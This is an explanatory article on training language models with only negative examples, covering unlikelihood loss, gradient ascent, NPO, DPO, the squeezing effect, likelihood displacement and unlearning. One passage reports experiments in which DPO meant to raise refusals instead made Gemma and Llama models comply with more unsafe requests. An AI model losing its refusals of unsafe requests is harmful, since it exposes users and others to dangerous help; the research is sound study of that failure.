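# Training language models on bad examples alone: unlikelihood, dispreference and negative preference losses

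## What does it mean to train a model on bad examples alone?

Negative-only training adjusts a language model using only examples of outputs it should not produce. In pre-training, by contrast, a model learns to predict large amounts of existing text, and later stages usually supply good answers to imitate or pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. A bad example carries less information than a good answer or a marked pair, because it rules out one output without showing what should replace it.

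Researchers have trained models on bad examples for several purposes. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, penalized words that text generators kept repeating. Researchers in machine unlearning try to remove the influence of particular documents from a finished model by making those documents less probable. Others have since used similar losses (a loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce) in work on safety and mathematical reasoning.

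### Tokens, responses and policies

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities always add up to one, so lowering one token's probability raises the probability of others, whether or not those others appear in the training data.

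The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the log-likelihood of the response:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Even a typical response is extremely improbable as an exact string. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability near $10^{-30}$ and a log-likelihood of about −69.

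"Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model seen as a probability distribution over responses. It is written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Many methods also keep a frozen copy of the model, usually from before the training began, as a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The log-ratio, $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, measures how much training has changed the probability of a single response. It starts at zero and becomes negative when the response becomes less likely.

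For whole distributions the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, write as

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\right]$$

The average is over responses drawn from $p$, so the order of the two distributions matters. Forward KL is KL(reference || policy) and reverse KL is KL(policy || reference). Suppose the reference model gives one response a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and training lowers the policy's probability for the second to 0.001. Forward KL is then about 0.37 and reverse KL about 0.10. If the two models' probabilities are swapped, so that the policy gives 0.1 to a response to which the reference model gives 0.001, forward KL is about 0.10 and reverse KL about 0.37. Forward KL grows fastest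 when the policy stops producing outputs that the reference model would produce, and reverse KL grows fastest when the policy starts producing outputs that the reference model almost never produces.

Bad outputs also differ in where they come from. On-policy negatives are sampled from the current model, while off-policy negatives come from a fixed dataset or another source. The current model may therefore already be very unlikely to generate an off-policy negative.

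### What remains of preference training without the good answer

The common way to train on human judgments is comparative. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one, $y_w$ (for "win"), over the other, $y_l$ (for "lose"). Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits a separate reward model to many such choices and then trains the policy to earn high reward, less a reverse-KL charge for drifting from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, which needs no separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves:

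$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell_w - \ell_l)\big)\right]$$

The symbols $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ stand for the log-ratios of $y_w$ and $y_l$. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any real number to a value between zero and one, and the positive constant $\beta$ controls how far the policy drifts from the reference model. The loss falls as the log-ratio of the preferred response increases relative to that of the rejected one.

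Now delete the preferred response. Its term vanishes, which amounts to fixing its log-ratio at zero, and a line of algebra leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Before the first update, the two models give the bad response the same probability, so the ratio is one and the loss is log 2. The loss falls toward zero as the probability of the bad response approaches zero, and it has no term for any other response.

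Two groups reached this expression and drew opposite conclusions from it, and we can't tell from the algebra which group was right. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, expected the expression to ruin the model because it only minimizes the probability of the bad response. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, multiplied it by a constant and made it their method, NPO.

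### Three penalties

NPO is already a fairly elaborate way to push an output down. There are simpler ones, and most methods build on one of them.

Gradient ascent takes the log-likelihood of the bad response as the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Ordinary training minimizes the same quantity with a minus sign in front, so minimizing this loss moves the model up the gradient that ordinary training moves down, which is why the method is called gradient ascent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, treat it as the standard form of negative learning. They also point out two awkward properties: the loss has no lower bound, and it specifies no target.

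The unlikelihood loss of Welleck and colleagues works on single tokens. Given a set $C_t$ of unwanted tokens at position $t$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{c \in C_t} \log\left(1 - \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

The unlikelihood loss is applied to individual tokens for a practical reason. A whole response might have a probability of $10^{-30}$, which would make the logarithm practically zero and leave nothing to minimize. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) still uses the loss as a baseline, alongside DPO and ordinary fine-tuning.

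A direct penalty drops the logarithm altogether:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{P}} = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This form follows from the objective that Abdolmaleki and colleagues start with, the expected probability that a response succeeds. If every response either succeeds or fails, that probability is one minus the total probability of the failures, so maximizing it means lowering the total probability of bad responses. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, contains a similar term. Its negative part, as Wang and colleagues write it, penalizes the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability under the policy that generated the sample. Averaging this ratio over samples from that policy gives the plain probability.

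### Where the bad examples come from

Some negative-only data come from legal requirements. European and Californian privacy rules give people a right to have their information deleted, and Zhang and colleagues cite this right, along with copyright, as a motive for unlearning. A deletion request identifies text to remove but doesn't provide a replacement. The text may otherwise be good, such as an accurate, well-written biography. Unlearning researchers call the material to be removed the forget set and the rest of the training data the retain set. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as if it had never seen the forget set.

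Hard tasks with a clear test of success are another source of bad examples. When every attempt at a programming exercise or a proof fails, there is no preferred response to pair with the failures. Abdolmaleki and colleagues point to such cases in code, mathematics and safety assurance. Safety work also produces explicit reports of harm. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 330,000 pairs of answers, each answer is labeled safe or unsafe, and Duan and colleagues used the unsafe ones as their negatives.

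Ordinary users also supply bad examples when they click a thumbs-down or complain. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, argue that companies can gather good-or-bad verdicts on single answers faster, more cheaply and in larger numbers than comparisons. That applies to both approval and disapproval, but disapproval is far more common in chat logs. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for remarks in which users react, unprompted, to the model's last answer. One of them read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 models. The 223 conversations left after dropping non-English and offensive ones contained 101 cases of feedback, 92 negative and nine positive. The researchers then used an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, to search 334,319 conversations. It returned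 173,859 pieces of feedback, with about 15 negative ones for each positive one. They find this unsurprising, since correcting the model may get the user a better answer, while thanking it will not.

These ratios overstate how common plain complaints are. Of the 92 negative cases, 37 were users repeating or rephrasing a request, and 24 were requests for clarification, which the authors place somewhere between praise and complaint. Only 31 were users telling the model it was wrong, and 18 of those included a correction. If only those 31 are counted, the ratio is a little over three to one. The automatic search also made many errors. On the hand-annotated conversations, 43 percent of what it flagged matched a human annotation, although it never mistook praise for complaint or complaint for praise.

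The researchers also did not train on complaints alone. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on positive examples, then continued with both positive and negative examples, after removing some of the negatives to balance the data. Adding the negatives modestly raised the model's win rate against the untuned original, from 70 to 74 percent, from 72 to 75 and from 78 to 79 under three automated judges.

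Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, annotated each turn of 109 conversations from LMSYS and from WildChat, a log of people using GPT models for everyday tasks. They too found that negative feedback was frequent in later turns and positive feedback was rare. They also give a reason to distrust the positive feedback, since the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than the others in both collections, and on inspection they saw users praising models for answering requests that a model should refuse. Annoyance at refusals explains little of the negative feedback, because refusals made up under 3 percent of responses in every group they sampled.

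### Are the preferred answers good?

Duan and colleagues raise a similar doubt about safety training datasets. They argue that the preferred response is often only the less harmful of two harmful ones. In PKU-SafeRLHF, both responses are unsafe in 47.08 percent of pairs, while 37.24 percent have a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one, which is the useful case. For the Llama 2 data, they give 35 and 18 percent. When both responses are unsafe, DPO favors a harmful response because it is less harmful than the other. Discarding the preferred response removes that problem, and the rejected one is still a valid example of what to avoid.

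Estimates of how many preferred responses are harmful depend heavily on the measure. A toxicity classifier trained for this kind of data flagged 33.88 percent of the preferred responses in HH, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, but only 8.03 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF, where nearly half are unsafe by the dataset's own labels. Perspective, a tool that mainly detects explicit toxicity, flagged 4.04 and 1.58 percent respectively. The negative labels also look noisy. The classifier flagged 46.65 percent of the responses labeled unsafe, compared with 40.71 percent of the dataset as a whole. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study noise in the negatives. Their case against trusting the preferred responses is therefore better supported than their claim that the negatives are much more reliable. That case also concerns only harmlessness, and a preferred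 response may still teach a model to be helpful.

### What the methods use besides bad labels

A method can do without examples labeled as good and still depend on information about what the model should do. Welleck and colleagues lower the probability of repeated tokens while raising the likelihood of ordinary human text. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2023 unlearning method by Yao and colleagues that combines gradient ascent with substitute answers for the model to imitate and a KL penalty on the retain set. These additions are anchors, which hold the policy near acceptable behavior during negative training. A reference model can also serve as an anchor because it preserves the behavior of a model that worked, even though nobody has labeled its outputs.

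Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, cites NPO, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), distributional dispreference optimization (D2O) and negative sample reinforcement (NSR) together as evidence for the power of negative signals. That grouping is too coarse for judging what bad examples can do alone. KTO normally trains on desirable responses as well. Ethayarajh and colleagues still matched DPO after removing up to 90 percent of those responses, but at least a tenth remained. D2O, the method of Duan and colleagues, contrasts human-labeled negatives with responses the model generates under instructions to avoid harm. The table separates the supervision each method requires from the positive information it gets in other ways. PMPO, the method of Abdolmaleki and colleagues, can run on its negative branch alone.

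| Method | Described by | Labels or negatives required | Positive information by another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood training | Welleck and colleagues | No human labels; a rule finds the unwanted tokens | Likelihood term on ordinary human text |
| Gradient ascent alone | Zhang and colleagues | A forget set | None |
| Gradient ascent with added losses (Yao and colleagues) | Zhang and colleagues | A forget set | Substitute answers; KL penalty on the retain set |
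| NPO | Zhang and colleagues | A forget set | Reference model, compared on the bad outputs only; optional likelihood term on the retain set |
| D2O | Duan and colleagues | Responses that people labeled harmful | The model's own samples, generated under moral instructions; reference model |
| KTO, full version | Ethayarajh and colleagues | Single responses labeled desirable or undesirable | Reference model, in addition to the desirable labels |
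| KTO, undesirable half only | Ethayarajh and colleagues | Responses labeled undesirable | Reference model, including a KL-based reference point |
| PMPO, negative branch | Abdolmaleki and colleagues | Responses labeled bad | Forward KL to the reference model |
| NSR | Cheng | Reasoning attempts marked incorrect | No reinforcement of correct attempts; the model's prior from pre-training |

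## Where does the probability go when an output is pushed down?

The softmax determines which other tokens gain the probability that a bad token loses, since the label doesn't specify them. At a single position in a text, the result can be derived with calculus and depends on the probabilities the model had before the update.

### The same direction at three speeds

Let $p_y$ be the probability of the bad token $y$ at one position. The gradient ascent loss there is $\log p_y$, and its derivative with respect to the logit of token $i$ is

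$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_i} = \mathbf{1}[i=y] - p_i$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[i=y]$ equals one for the bad token and zero for every other. Training moves each logit against its derivative by a step size $\eta$:

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = \eta\, p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

Gradient ascent lowers the bad token's logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to its own probability. The decrease nears its maximum as the bad token's probability, $p_y$, approaches zero, so gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens that the model has almost stopped producing.

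By the chain rule, the update for the unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1-p_y)$, is the gradient ascent update multiplied by $p_y/(1-p_y)$. For the direct penalty, the multiplier is $p_y$. All three penalties therefore move the logits in the same direction but by different amounts. For a bad token with a probability of 0.01, the unlikelihood update is about a hundredth of the gradient ascent update. The two updates are equal when the token's probability is one half, and the unlikelihood update is larger above that.

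For a whole response, gradient ascent applies its update at every position, using the probabilities at that position. NPO multiplies the sum of these updates by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the policy's probability for the response divided by the reference model's. This factor starts at one and shrinks as the response becomes less likely, but it is the same for every token.

Welleck and colleagues derived the unlikelihood gradient with their likelihood term included. Per unit of step size, raising the correct token lowers the logit of each uninvolved token by $p_i$, while penalizing a bad token with weight $\alpha$ raises that logit by $\alpha\, p_i\, p_y/(1-p_y)$. The uninvolved token's logit therefore rises only if the bad token's probability $p_y$ exceeds $1/(1+\alpha)$, which is one half when $\alpha$ is one. Welleck and colleagues present this as the condition for other tokens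 to gain probability, but a token whose logit rises can still lose probability if another logit rises more.

### Four tokens

In this example, the vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The table gives their probabilities after one update with a step size of 1.

| Update | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
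| Gradient ascent on D | 0.708 | 0.208 | 0.072 | 0.013 |
| Unlikelihood on D | 0.607 | 0.248 | 0.098 | 0.047 |
| Direct penalty on D | 0.606 | 0.248 | 0.099 | 0.047 |
| Gradient ascent on A | 0.454 | 0.362 | 0.125 | 0.059 |
| Unlikelihood on A | 0.382 | 0.421 | 0.135 | 0.062 |
| Direct penalty on A | 0.513 | 0.316 | 0.115 | 0.056 |

When gradient ascent penalizes D, tokens B and C also lose probability, although neither was labeled bad. A gains 0.108, with only about a third of that coming from D and the rest from B and C. When A is penalized instead, every other token gains probability, B the most.

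For small steps a simple condition separates winners from losers. A token $i$ other than the bad one gains probability exactly when

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$$

The sum of squares is 0.435 in this example. If D is the bad token, the threshold is 0.385, and only A is above it, so only A gains. If A is the bad token, the threshold is negative and every other token gains. The threshold is highest when the model is confident and the bad token is rare. All three penalties have the same threshold, so unlikelihood on D also takes probability from B and C, but the amounts are tiny.

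A likely token becomes unlikely as training penalizes it. After three gradient ascent steps on A, the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.102, 0.712, 0.132 and 0.054. C and D begin to lose probability on the third step, because B has by then replaced A as the most likely token.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this movement of probability the squeezing effect. They proved that, in a single gradient ascent step on a softmax classifier with fixed input features, the bad class always loses probability and the most likely of the other classes always gains it. The most likely alternative gains because its logit rises at least as much as any other. They describe the remaining patterns as trends. Likely classes tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it, and the effect tends to be stronger when the distribution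 is more peaked or the bad class is less likely.

Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), offers an intuition for the second result. A token's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. An update can lower that fraction by shrinking the numerator or enlarging the denominator, and raising the largest logit enlarges the denominator fastest.

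To test the trends, Ren and Sutherland built a classifier with 50 classes and random features. When every class had a probability of about 0.02, one negative step spread the lost probability evenly. They then gave classes 5 to 11 high probabilities and penalized class 11, the most probable. Classes 6, 9 and 10 gained the lost probability, and the others hardly changed. Finally, they penalized class 42, which had a probability of roughly $10^{-5}$. Class 11 rose sharply and all the other classes fell, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was more pronounced with 1,000 classes, and language models usually have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens.

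The same researchers then looked for squeezing in six language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs from either of two datasets. On 500 of the prompts they tracked the preferred and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions and strings of random words. None of these became more likely during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they took the model's most likely next token at each position of the preferred response and added up the log-probabilities. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data), whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses had raised the log-likelihood of those responses from −130 to −90. The total measures how concentrated the predictions have become. The tokens may not form fluent text, because the model predicts each one from the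 preceding part of the preferred response, not from the other tokens chosen. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration helps explain why over-trained models repeat phrases, but the measurement doesn't establish that.

DPO also raises the probability of a preferred response, which complicates the link between the classifier and the language models. Suppose both responses are single tokens that follow the same text. Raising the preferred token $y_w$ adds $\eta(\mathbf{1}[i=y_w] - p_i)$ to each logit, and penalizing the rejected token $y_l$ adds $\eta(p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=y_l])$. The two $p_i$ terms cancel, so only the logits of the two named tokens move. Ren argues that squeezing occurs under DPO because the cancellation is exact only where the two responses share the same preceding text, and longer responses soon diverge. In a small model with 16 tokens that predicted each token from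 the one before it, training on positive sequences alone flattened the distributions, while training on positive and negative sequences together made them more peaked. Negative-only training has no positive update to cancel the penalty's $p_i$ term, so the classifier is a better model of it than of DPO.

### Why off-policy negatives do more damage

Penalizing an on-policy response is like the update on A in the four-token example, because the model gave most of the response's tokens fairly high probability. An off-policy response can contain improbable tokens, and penalizing those is like the update on D. Ren and Sutherland use this difference to explain why DPO tends to work better with on-policy responses.

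The effect of the penalty also depends on how often the trainer applies it. Suppose D is the only bad token and the negatives come from the current model, so D appears in about one draw out of twenty. Averaged over many draws, the gradient ascent update is 0.05 times the update for a single D, which equals the update of the direct penalty. Sampling therefore supplies the factor $p_y$ that gradient ascent lacks, while a fixed dataset does not, because the frequency of D in it was set when it was compiled. Sampling gives only partial protection, because each D drawn still brings a full gradient ascent step, and samples that the trainer collects once and reuses become off-policy as the model changes, as A did after three steps.

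Ren and Sutherland's own remedy, oddly, is to make the rejected responses more likely first. In the fine-tuning stage before DPO, they trained the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer rare when DPO began to push them down. Before DPO, this model won 47 percent of comparisons with a normally trained one, with either ChatGPT or Claude as judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69 percent according to ChatGPT and 60 percent according to Claude, but both figures were lower after six epochs.

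A later test of the extra fine-tuning was less favorable. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, found that DPO on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model lowered the log-likelihood of preferred responses by 11.9 without the extra fine-tuning and by 12.2 with it. The fine-tuning did reduce the drop for unrelated responses, from about 27.6 to 20.3. Ren and Sutherland observe that in many preference pairs both responses are reasonable, which makes it harmless to teach the rejected one first. That reasoning does not apply to a dataset of dangerous instructions or private records.

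### From one position to a whole network

So far each update has changed the logits at one position only. In a neural network the same parameters produce the logits everywhere. The network turns the text so far into a hidden embedding $h$, a long list of numbers, and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ that holds one row, the unembedding, for each token. If training changes only $W$, then penalizing token $y$ after text $u$ changes the logits after another text $o$ by

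$$\Delta z(o) = \eta\, \langle h_o, h_u \rangle \left(p(u) - e_y\right)$$

where $p(u)$ is the list of token probabilities after $u$, $e_y$ is a list of zeros with a one in the place of the bad token, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two embeddings point the same way. Wherever the network represents the text much as it represents $u$, the bad token goes down and the favorites at $u$ go up. This happens even if the bad token is the correct one after $o$. It also means that the size of the hidden embeddings scales the step, so the effective step can be much larger than the learning rate suggests.

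These small effects add up across preference pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares a gradient step on one pair with a step on many. The single-pair step raised the probability of the preferred response and of responses similar in meaning, lowered that of the rejected response, and hardly changed unrelated ones. With many pairs, the gradient from one pair also changed the probabilities of related responses in other pairs, which the paper suggests may be why preferred responses lose probability. Ren similarly explains that in DPO any one rejected response pushes only weakly on a distant preferred one, but a dataset contains thousands of rejected responses.

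### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, directly studied the falling probability of preferred responses and named it likelihood displacement. They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the training loss also falls. DPO permits this because its loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between the preferred and dispreferred responses. Displacement is benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

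Razin and colleagues found that a preferred answer can lose probability even when a model trains on a single prompt with one-token answers. Limited model capacity, long responses and large training sets, the causes proposed earlier, are therefore not necessary for the drop. In their experiments, the model had to agree or disagree with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and variants of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39 while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" rose. Some large drops were harmless. When they trained the same model to prefer "Yes" over "No", "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability went to other spellings of "yes".

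Their theory explains the reversals through the unembeddings. It treats the hidden embeddings as free parameters, a common simplification, and assumes very small steps. For a single pair of one-token responses, the log-probability of any third token $v$ then changes at a rate proportional to

$$\langle W_v,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

plus a term that is the same for every such token. Unembeddings partly encode meaning. If the two answers mean nearly the same thing, most of what they share cancels in the subtraction, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred answer. Tokens that lie along it gain probability, whatever they mean.

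For longer responses, hidden embeddings matter as well. Razin and colleagues condensed their result into the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \left\langle \sum_k h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}},\; \sum_{k'} h_{x,\,y_{l,<k'}} \right\rangle - \left\| \sum_k h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}} \right\|^2$$

Each sum adds up the hidden embeddings along one response, and a higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. The exact theorem weights each inner product by a coefficient that changes during training. The score sets these coefficients to one because they were mostly positive in the models examined. The researchers trained on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. Groups with higher scores always led to larger losses in the probability of the preferred responses, while the lowest-scoring groups led to some gains. Two simpler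 measures, the number of edits separating the responses and the similarity of their final embeddings, did not predict the losses.

In a practical test, Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often, though both already refused most of them. They generated two responses to each SORRY-Bench prompt, labeled refusals as preferable and trained the models on these pairs. The refusal rate on the training prompts instead fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO was pushing down one refusal while raising another, much as in the "No" and "Never" case.

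Filtering the preference pairs solved the problem in these experiments. The researchers adjusted the CHES score for response length and kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores. These pairs tended to contain one refusal and one compliant answer. DPO on this set raised refusal rates. Adding a likelihood term for the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less. Keeping up to 15 percent of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5 percent, but above 15 percent refusal rates fell again.

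Each model in the refusal experiment generated its own negatives, so they were on-policy. On-policy sampling may reduce squeezing, but it does not protect against a bad example that closely resembles the good behavior.

### Without a preferred response

Part of this theory survives when the preferred response is gone. Under the same simplifying assumptions, gradient ascent on a single bad token $y$ changes the logit of token $i$ at the rate

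$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \|h\|^2\left(p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=y]\right) + \left\langle W_i,\; \sum_j p_j W_j - W_y \right\rangle$$

The first term is the squeezing update from the four-token example. The second has the same form as Razin and colleagues' expression, but with the model's average prediction, $\sum_j p_j W_j$, in place of the preferred token. A negative-only update therefore moves the model away from the bad token and toward what it already tended to produce. It also causes a further change that depends on the geometry of the unembeddings.

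The CHES score can't be used with negative-only training because it compares the bad response with a preferred one, but the danger it detects remains. If the preferred responses were removed from the refusal dataset, most of the remaining "bad" examples would be refusals. Gradient ascent on them would make the model less likely to refuse, with no preferred responses to counteract the effect. Labels that mean only "worse than the alternative" are therefore poorly suited to negative-only training.

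Unlearning experiments give direct evidence of where the probability goes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, applied gradient ascent and NPO to Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU, a benchmark that tests the removal of private facts. NPO lowered the probability of the original answers from 0.98 to 0.06, but when asked which language a certain author writes in, the model still answered English, in different words. The researchers attribute this to squeezing, in which the penalty lowers the probability of one exact sentence and that probability moves to the model's next most likely responses, here paraphrases of the same sentence. After gradient ascent, the model answered the same kind of question by repeating a single word. That model scored close to zero on every standard forgetting measure, which counts as successful forgetting.

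One remedy is to also penalize the outputs that would otherwise gain probability. One version penalizes the model's most likely tokens, and another samples complete high-confidence responses and trains the model to forget them too. This makes sense when the likely alternatives contain the same unwanted fact, but in other negative-only tasks they may be the outputs the trainer wants.

The one-position derivation explains only part of what *ReLearn* (2025) reports. In a Llama 2 model that had several plausible next tokens, NPO made the former runner-up the new favorite, as happened with B in the four-token example. Under gradient ascent, suppression continued through the high-probability tokens until the probability lay on random ones. In a Gemma model with a single dominant token, the probability moved to random tokens immediately. With fixed features, repeated gradient ascent on one token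 would concentrate probability on the best alternative rather than scatter it. The scattering must come from something the derivation leaves out, such as changes in the hidden embeddings or penalties on many different tokens in similar contexts, and it is part of the collapse that occurs over many updates.

### Damping the push

If the harm comes from pushing down outputs that are already unlikely, the natural fix is to push them down less. DPO's gradient does weaken once the preferred response is well ahead of the rejected one. But *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of vision-language models, finds that it often doesn't weaken enough for "easy negatives", bad responses that the model already rejects, and identifies these as the source of squeezing.

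Mouiche and Bahi multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate,

$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(s - \tau)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, $\tau$ is a threshold and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the gate closes. With their settings of 0.10 and 50, the gate is almost fully open for likely responses and closes to about 0.7 percent for extremely unlikely ones. A second version bases $s$ on the response's least likely tokens. In the Pythia experiment the two versions turned the 11.9 drop for preferred responses into gains of 1.2 and 1.3, and they cut the loss for unrelated responses from 27.6 to between 1.4 and 3.9. The gap between preferred and rejected responses still widened, by 8.5 to 8.9 instead of 14.5. An older variant, Cal-DPO, achieved much of this without a gate, with a gain of 1.0 for preferred responses and a loss of 3.0 for unrelated ones.

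The gate does for DPO roughly what the factor $p_y/(1-p_y)$ does for the unlikelihood loss, except that it is based on a whole response. Part of its benefit depends on having a preferred response, because the gate keeps the measured gap small and so prolongs the upward push on that response. In negative-only training, the gate would only weaken the downward push, and Mouiche and Bahi did not test that effect alone.

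Averaging over a response can also hide which tokens lose the most probability. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of likelihood displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities drop far more than the rest, and reduces the displacement with a regularizer that acts through low-likelihood tokens.

Other recent methods rely on a preferred response, which limits their use when training on bad examples alone. *ACPO* (2026) puts most of the training pressure on the rejected response in vision-language models, while the preferred one stays roughly steady. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. It proves that a penalty $f$, a function of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, can resist displacement only if its minimum lies at a ratio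 of one or more. The paper does not show that this condition is sufficient.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, leave the loss alone and change how the optimizer follows it. They track the vector $p - e_y$, which sets the direction of each update. A negative step enlarges this vector fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, one step multiplies it by about

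$$1 + |\eta|\,\mu\left(\lambda - |\tilde\rho|\,\lambda^2\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the squared length of the hidden embedding. The subtracted term is their correction. It comes from evaluating the gradient at slightly altered parameters, $|\tilde\rho|$ sets its strength, and it acts most strongly where the growth is fastest. The sign of the alteration matters, because the usual version of the technique makes squeezing worse on negative steps.

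Their toy experiment includes a phase of purely negative training, in which they penalized class 1 in a three-class model they had taught to predict class 0. With plain gradient ascent, the probabilities of classes 1 and 2 both fell, and only that of class 0 rose. The correction suppressed this effect. They tested it on language models (GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B) only within DPO, where preferred responses became more likely, rejected ones lost probability more slowly, and the most confident responses stopped gaining probability.

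## What did unlikelihood training fix in generated text?

By 2019, language models predicted human text well but often wrote dull, repetitive text. The problem was worst when a program searched for the most probable continuation. Greedy search does this by taking the most probable token at each step, and beam search does it by keeping several partial continuations and extending the most probable ones. Both tended to repeat the same words or phrases. Given an opening about a song with lyrics in several languages, one model listed Spanish and Italian a few times and then repeated "Portuguese" until it reached the length limit.

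Welleck and colleagues measured repetition on Wikipedia articles. Under greedy search, 43 percent of the four-word sequences in their model's continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.5 percent in human text. Even when the model was only predicting the next word of a human article, its top prediction had already appeared in the previous 128 words 62 percent of the time, while the true next word had done so 49 percent of the time. Its top predictions included about 11,600 different words, compared with 18,900 in the articles.

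The usual remedies changed how a program chose words from the model's probabilities. Beam blocking prevents any sequence of a given length from occurring twice. Nucleus (top-p) sampling picks at random from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold $p$. Welleck and colleagues objected that these methods leave the faulty probabilities unchanged.

### Two objectives for two flaws

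Other researchers had suggested that the Transformer architecture favors repetition, or that repetition is a property of human language. Welleck and colleagues accepted that such factors might contribute, but considered the likelihood objective a primary cause and identified two flaws in it. It rewards fitting the whole next-token distribution, while greedy and beam search depend on the few most probable tokens. It also trains the model only to continue human text, but during generation the model has to continue its own text, where small errors accumulate.

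Their token-level objective addresses the first flaw. At each position $t$ of a human text it adds a penalty to the ordinary likelihood term:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\left(1 - \pi_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\right), \qquad C_t = \{x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}\} \setminus \{x_t\}$$

Every earlier word in the passage counts as a bad prediction unless it is the actual next word, so nobody has to label bad examples. If "ship" has appeared once, the loss penalizes "ship" at every later position where the author wrote something else. This discourages repeats and also very common words, because they appear in almost every context.

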